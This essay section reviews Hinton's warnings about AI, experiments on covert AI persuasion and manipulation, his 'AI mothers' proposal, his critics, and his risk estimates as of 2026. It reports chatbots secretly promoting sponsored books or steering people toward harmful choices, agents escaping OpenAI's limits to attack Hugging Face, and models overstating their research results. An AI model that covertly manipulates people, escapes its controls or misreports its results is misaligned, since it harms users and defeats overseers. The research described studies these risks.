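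A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science), suggests that personal details matter little. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Personalising the arguments increased the shift in agreement by 0.43 points on average, while using ten times more computing power in training increased it by about 1.6.

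The most effective prompting strategy was to tell the model to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Subtler techniques, such as recasting an issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So far, then, models have persuaded people by making many claims, some of them false, rather than by Machiavellian manipulation.

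*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the best 2026 study, compared AI models with expert persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned more if they did well. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. After coaching from the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

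The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. When they followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

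One result is closer to Hinton's worry. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People could be misled without sensing it, even though they knew someone was arguing with them.

### Steering people who do not notice

In all these experiments the model argued openly for a position, and in Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three-quarters of the time. Open argument gives people a chance to resist. In three-round chats with ChatGPT about misconceptions in economics, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that the model persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Hinton feared influence that comes without such a warning, as it does for the child with the peas.

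In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this with a shopping task. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed nothing.

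| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent instead | 40.7% | 9.5% |

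Hiding the intent reduced the chatbot's success rate by about a third, but it still persuaded nearly twice as many people as the search engine did, and only 14.6% of them reported noticing any bias. The labels barely helped. The same tactics may work less well on bigger decisions, though, because most people care more about their politics or savings than about which free novel they get.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether an AI assistant could steer people toward choices that would harm them. Its 233 participants discussed imaginary problems with either a neutral assistant or one that had a hidden aim. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with someone close, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The gap was also wide for financial choices,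 though the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. Over 86% of people who used the manipulative assistant called it helpful. Another version, given a set of established psychological tactics, was no more effective. The sample was small, and the decisions had no real consequences for participants.

The results are less uniform at larger scale. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. They gave Gemini 3 Pro covert goals and compared its influence with that of one-sided information cards. The model changed more minds than the cards on public policy and investments. On health supplements its results were mixed, and in one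 condition it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues such as appeals to fear appeared in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. A higher rate of cues did not reliably predict greater success.

Together these studies make it plausible that a machine could steer people unnoticed, at least in small decisions. But the researchers supplied the hidden goal in every case, so whether a machine would adopt its own still depends on the argument about control. The studies also did not test a trained overseer who expects manipulation and can check the machine's statements against other evidence. Hinton would reply that a much smarter machine could fool that person too, but this is an extrapolation that no current experiment can settle.

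### From no solution to "AI mothers"

Hinton had no remedy to offer in May 2023, but at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 he proposed that people stop trying to dominate AI and instead build systems that care for them as a mother cares for her baby. His reason, which Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes from CNN, was that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

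This moves the safeguard from the machine's surroundings to its goals. If people cannot keep a smarter machine from getting control, their safety depends on what it wants to do with that control. Hinton said that even if these AI mothers could rewrite themselves, most would not want to lose the maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. Omohundro had warned that machines would resist changes to their goals, and here that tendency would work in people's favour. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, Hinton also argued that only AIs of this kind would protect people from rogue ones.

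The main objection is that nobody knows how to give machines maternal instincts. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said so himself, while urging researchers to work on it. Human mothers got their instincts from evolution, and his own argument begins with the fact that machines did not evolve. Engineers would have to train a machine to care and then confirm that it did, but a system that only behaved as if it cared might pass their tests. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for making predictions, in which case talk of instincts is misplaced.

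Others dislike the relationship he has in mind. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, called it the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. TechCentral.ie (2026) objected to the gender roles in the image of AI as a mother. It also quotes Hinton's reason for preferring a mother to an assistant: "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother". Being unable to fire the machine is a drawback if it has a mistaken idea of what is good for people, because they would have no way to correct it.

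The comparison also overstates how much control a baby has. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. The parent who manipulates a child by offering peas or cauliflower is presumably loving too. Under Hinton's proposal, people would still be in the child's position, and their safety would depend on the machine's good intentions.

LeCun responded more warmly to the proposal than he had to the warnings. He wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was describing a simplified version of what LeCun himself had advocated for years, AI built so that it can pursue only the objectives people give it, within guardrails. LeCun wanted those guardrails to include submission to humans as well as empathy, but Hinton does not expect a machine much smarter than people to submit.

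## How were the warnings received, and how has the forecast fared?

Most of the people who responded to Hinton in May 2023 disagreed about how much attention a future danger deserved when AI was already doing harm, and about who would gain from the alarm. They did not challenge his account of weights and copies.

Yoshua Bengio came closest to agreeing. On the day of the EmTech session, he told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). He attributed their difference to temperament, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist. Unlike Hinton, Bengio worried mainly about people using chatbots for disinformation and cyberattacks. He told Heaven that he had seen no solid argument against risks as large as those Hinton described, but that "excessive fear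 can be paralyzing", according to AI Business.

At the end of his article, Heaven shared Hinton's bleak view of people's ability to act together against serious threats, and he thought AI could do real damage to jobs and equality. But he could not see how large language models would lead to robot overlords. For that step, Hinton had an argument about what a capable planner would find useful but, in 2023, hardly any evidence from real systems.

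Aidan Gomez was harsher. He co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of modern language models and ran Cohere, the start-up in which Hinton had invested. He told O'Brien that the idea of models getting access to nuclear weapons was unproductive and harmed practical policy work. Hinton's argument does not require a model to get that access itself, though, because his remark about Machiavelli concerned models manipulating people who already have it.

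### Present harms

Other critics thought Hinton had spoken too late and about the wrong danger. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade at the company, especially about the 2020 ousting of her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Mitchell lost her job in the aftermath. She told O'Brien that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

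Meredith Whittaker, the Signal Foundation president who had organised Google staff against a Pentagon drone contract, called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker was stunned that anyone could say this about harms that fall hardest on people with little power. She also said that large models showed no sign of consciousness and that people could still unplug the servers.

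Hinton has answers to those last two points. His argument does not require consciousness, and he expected a manipulative machine to persuade people not to pull the plug. Whittaker's complaint about his silence is harder to answer. Hinton had told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker replied that doing so was not more effective, because employees can put pressure on a company by withholding their work together, which someone who has left cannot do.

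Gebru had stated her position before Hinton spoke. On 31 March 2023 she, Mitchell and two co-authors responded to the pause letter by attributing AI's harms to the people and companies deploying it. They wanted regulators to address those companies' practices instead of imagined powerful machines. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, replied to Hinton by name on 15 May and warned against science fiction presented as science. They argued that focusing on imagined risks does a disservice to people whom AI is harming now. They included environmental damage among the present harms, with a medium-sized data centre using an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day. Some AI researchers agreed. A June 2023 article in The Conversation described machines that beat people at every task as an even more speculative idea than human-level AI.

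A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday does damage because it encourages countries to race for an all-powerful technology, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected to critics who wanted to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people can talk about both existential risk and present harms.

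Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about existential risk crowds out worry about immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more throughout. This is good evidence that the public is not distracted, but it does not settle the question for legislators and newspapers, whose time and space are more limited. In a June article, Fortune (2023) judged that the people warning of doomsday commanded the public narrative.

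### Who gains from the alarm

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that month that the regulation these warnings invited could create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. In October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, similarly said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

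Hinton took this as a claim that the extinction risk was a conspiracy by big technology companies. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he cited his own departure as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Business Insider reports that Yann LeCun sided with Ng. A year earlier, VentureBeat notes, LeCun and Hinton had both been defending their field against critics who said it had "hit a wall".

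Hinton's departure is good evidence that he meant what he said. It does not refute Ng's complaint about the companies, because a sincere warning can still help a large firm obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The danger may be real even if the large firms benefit. The critics had interests too, since Andreessen invests in start-ups and Gomez ran one.

### The extinction statement and what followed

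On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it with hundreds of others (Russon, 2023, *Forget human extinction*). Brauner and Chan count more than 100 professors of AI among the signatories, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Unlike the pause letter, the statement contained no call to stop, so Hinton could sign it without asking for something he thought would never happen.

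Critics replied within a day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If not, it was unclear why the danger was as urgent as a pandemic or a war in progress. This objection is strong against an executive who signs and then carries on as before. It is weaker against Hinton, who put the danger 5 to 20 years away, because a danger at that distance can justify urgent research without an immediate shutdown.

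Much of what governments did about AI in 2023 was under way before Hinton spoke. O'Brien reports that the White House had already called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for a meeting on 4 May, and that European lawmakers were speeding up talks on new AI rules, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter had also put pressure on governments to act, and there is no evidence that these events would have gone differently without Hinton.

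His effect on the press is easier to establish, because so many articles that month were about him. In October 2023 he told a Toronto audience that he was "quite optimistic that people are listening", according to CP24 (2023). He has since had more direct access to politicians. Ma's article shows him at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026, after he addressed a briefing for senators. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack. The body would also record when containment fails, according to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026).

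### From "not inconceivable" to 10–20%

Hinton gave no probability of catastrophe in May 2023, either in Heaven's article or at EmTech. When CBS asked him in March how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports. He gave probabilities later, but they do not all measure the same thing.

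| When | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Later in 2023 | About 10% | AI has catastrophic results for humanity |
| February 2024 | 50% | AI becomes smarter than people within 20 years |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Humanity dies out within 30 years |
| September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone within 10 years |
| October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades |

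*辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates Hinton's first estimate of 10% to 2023 and says he raised it a year later. He gave the 50% figure in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford, which Analytics India Magazine quotes, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the same odds that June. The 10–20% range dates from a BBC radio interview in December 2024. Fortune still gave it as his view in June 2026, with the same 30-year limit.

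The September 2026 figure comes from an interview on the BBC's Newsnight. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton thought 10% was a reasonable estimate and said it would be silly to say 1%, though he also said that nobody knew how to make such an estimate. *"AI教父"辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026) covers the interview.

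If he meant the ten years literally, he had become more worried than his usual range suggests. A constant risk of 10% per decade comes to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three decades. But he may not have meant it so exactly, since he had told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his were a "wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*. His public figure is also partly a compromise. In a mid-2024 question session with METR, a group that tests AI systems, he said his own estimate was above 50% and that he gave a lower one because other experts were less worried.

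### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rejected Hinton's 10–20% estimate in a September 2026 podcast interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang said, adding that a claim does not become scientific because it comes from a scientist. He called such predictions "hurtful" because they could scare young people away from college, and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

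Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific and was trying to convey that the risk was serious. He said that anyone told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would stay off it. Constantin reports that Hinton also said AI agents escaping control and communicating with each other had sounded like fantasy not long before, "and it's all happened". Alongside the remark, the Guardian mentioned an attack that year on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits.

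Huang is right that no research produced the 10% figure. A bus company can estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, but there is no record of earlier species building something smarter than themselves. Hinton accepts this in his reply, but if the figure only conveys seriousness, he has no basis for preferring 10% to 5% or 30%. His claim that 1% would be silly has no more research behind it than the 10% does. Still, the lack of a measured probability is not evidence that the risk is small, and the bus comparison holds as long as the chance is large enough to act on.

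Huang and Hinton are closer on what companies should do than their exchange suggests. According to Wallstreetcn's report of the interview, Huang said a laboratory that thinks it has lost control should release nothing until it has regained it. He said Nvidia devotes 80% of its development effort to verification, whereas AI laboratories put about 80% into capability and 20% into safety. He thought they should gradually reverse that ratio. Hinton had called in 2023 for companies to hold off scaling until they knew whether they could control the result. The two disagree about whether control is an ordinary engineering problem. Huang thinks it is and that isolating the software will help solve it, but Hinton doubts that isolation can contain a machine that can manipulate the people guarding it.

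### The radiologists

Huang's best example of a failed prediction is from 2016, when Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. That overstates what Hinton said, but his advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad.

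Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists. Huang says demand has grown because AI helps them get through more cases, which brings in more money. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

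The Observation Deck blames the error on Hinton knowing a lot about AI and little about radiologists' work, which involves much more than reading scans. In 2016 he reasoned that a machine would see far more scans than any person could, and he later made the same point with his comparison to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. He may well have been right about that advantage, but he misjudged what the job involves. People could make the same mistake about AI in general if they judge it by the tasks that are easiest to test.

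Hinton expected AI too soon in radiology, but by 2023 he thought his old estimate of 30 to 50 years for machines smarter than people had been much too long.

### The 5-to-20-year forecast in December 2026

Hinton tweeted his new estimate on 3 May 2023. He predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", and added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people. That range runs from May 2028 to May 2043.

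Progress since 2023 makes the early part of the window look more plausible than it did then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR finds that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 more doublings, or 22 months. That would be in the autumn of 2028, a few months after Hinton's window opens. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the trend may not last or carry over to other work.

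In mathematics, models have gone well past what most people expected in 2023, when Hinton put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many arithmetic steps certain calculations need (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

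Models have done worse at finding new research methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. In Epoch's test the models had to decide what was worth trying and judge honestly whether it had worked, whereas a mathematician who asks for a proof has already chosen the problem and can check the answer.

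Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that Hinton thinks AI is close to developing its own successors without human help. If so, progress could speed up sharply, but Epoch's result suggests that models still lack part of what they would need. Hinton has also shortened his estimate of when AI will have human-like abilities. He says in Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that it could happen in ten years or less, and he gave Newsnight a similar timescale for the danger from AI.

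Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) said 2047. Both dates fall after Hinton's window. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. The milestone is also demanding, since a single occupation could delay it for years.

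Hinton did not define "smarter than people", so any verdict depends on the test. One superhuman skill is not enough, because calculators have had one for decades. The institute's milestone would certainly be enough. A fair test would fall between the two, perhaps AI that outperforms skilled people at most intellectual work, including choosing what to work on. No system had passed that test by December 2026. If none has passed it by May 2043, the forecast of 5 to 20 years will have been wrong, though Hinton allowed for that outcome in the Romanes Lecture by giving a probability of 50%.
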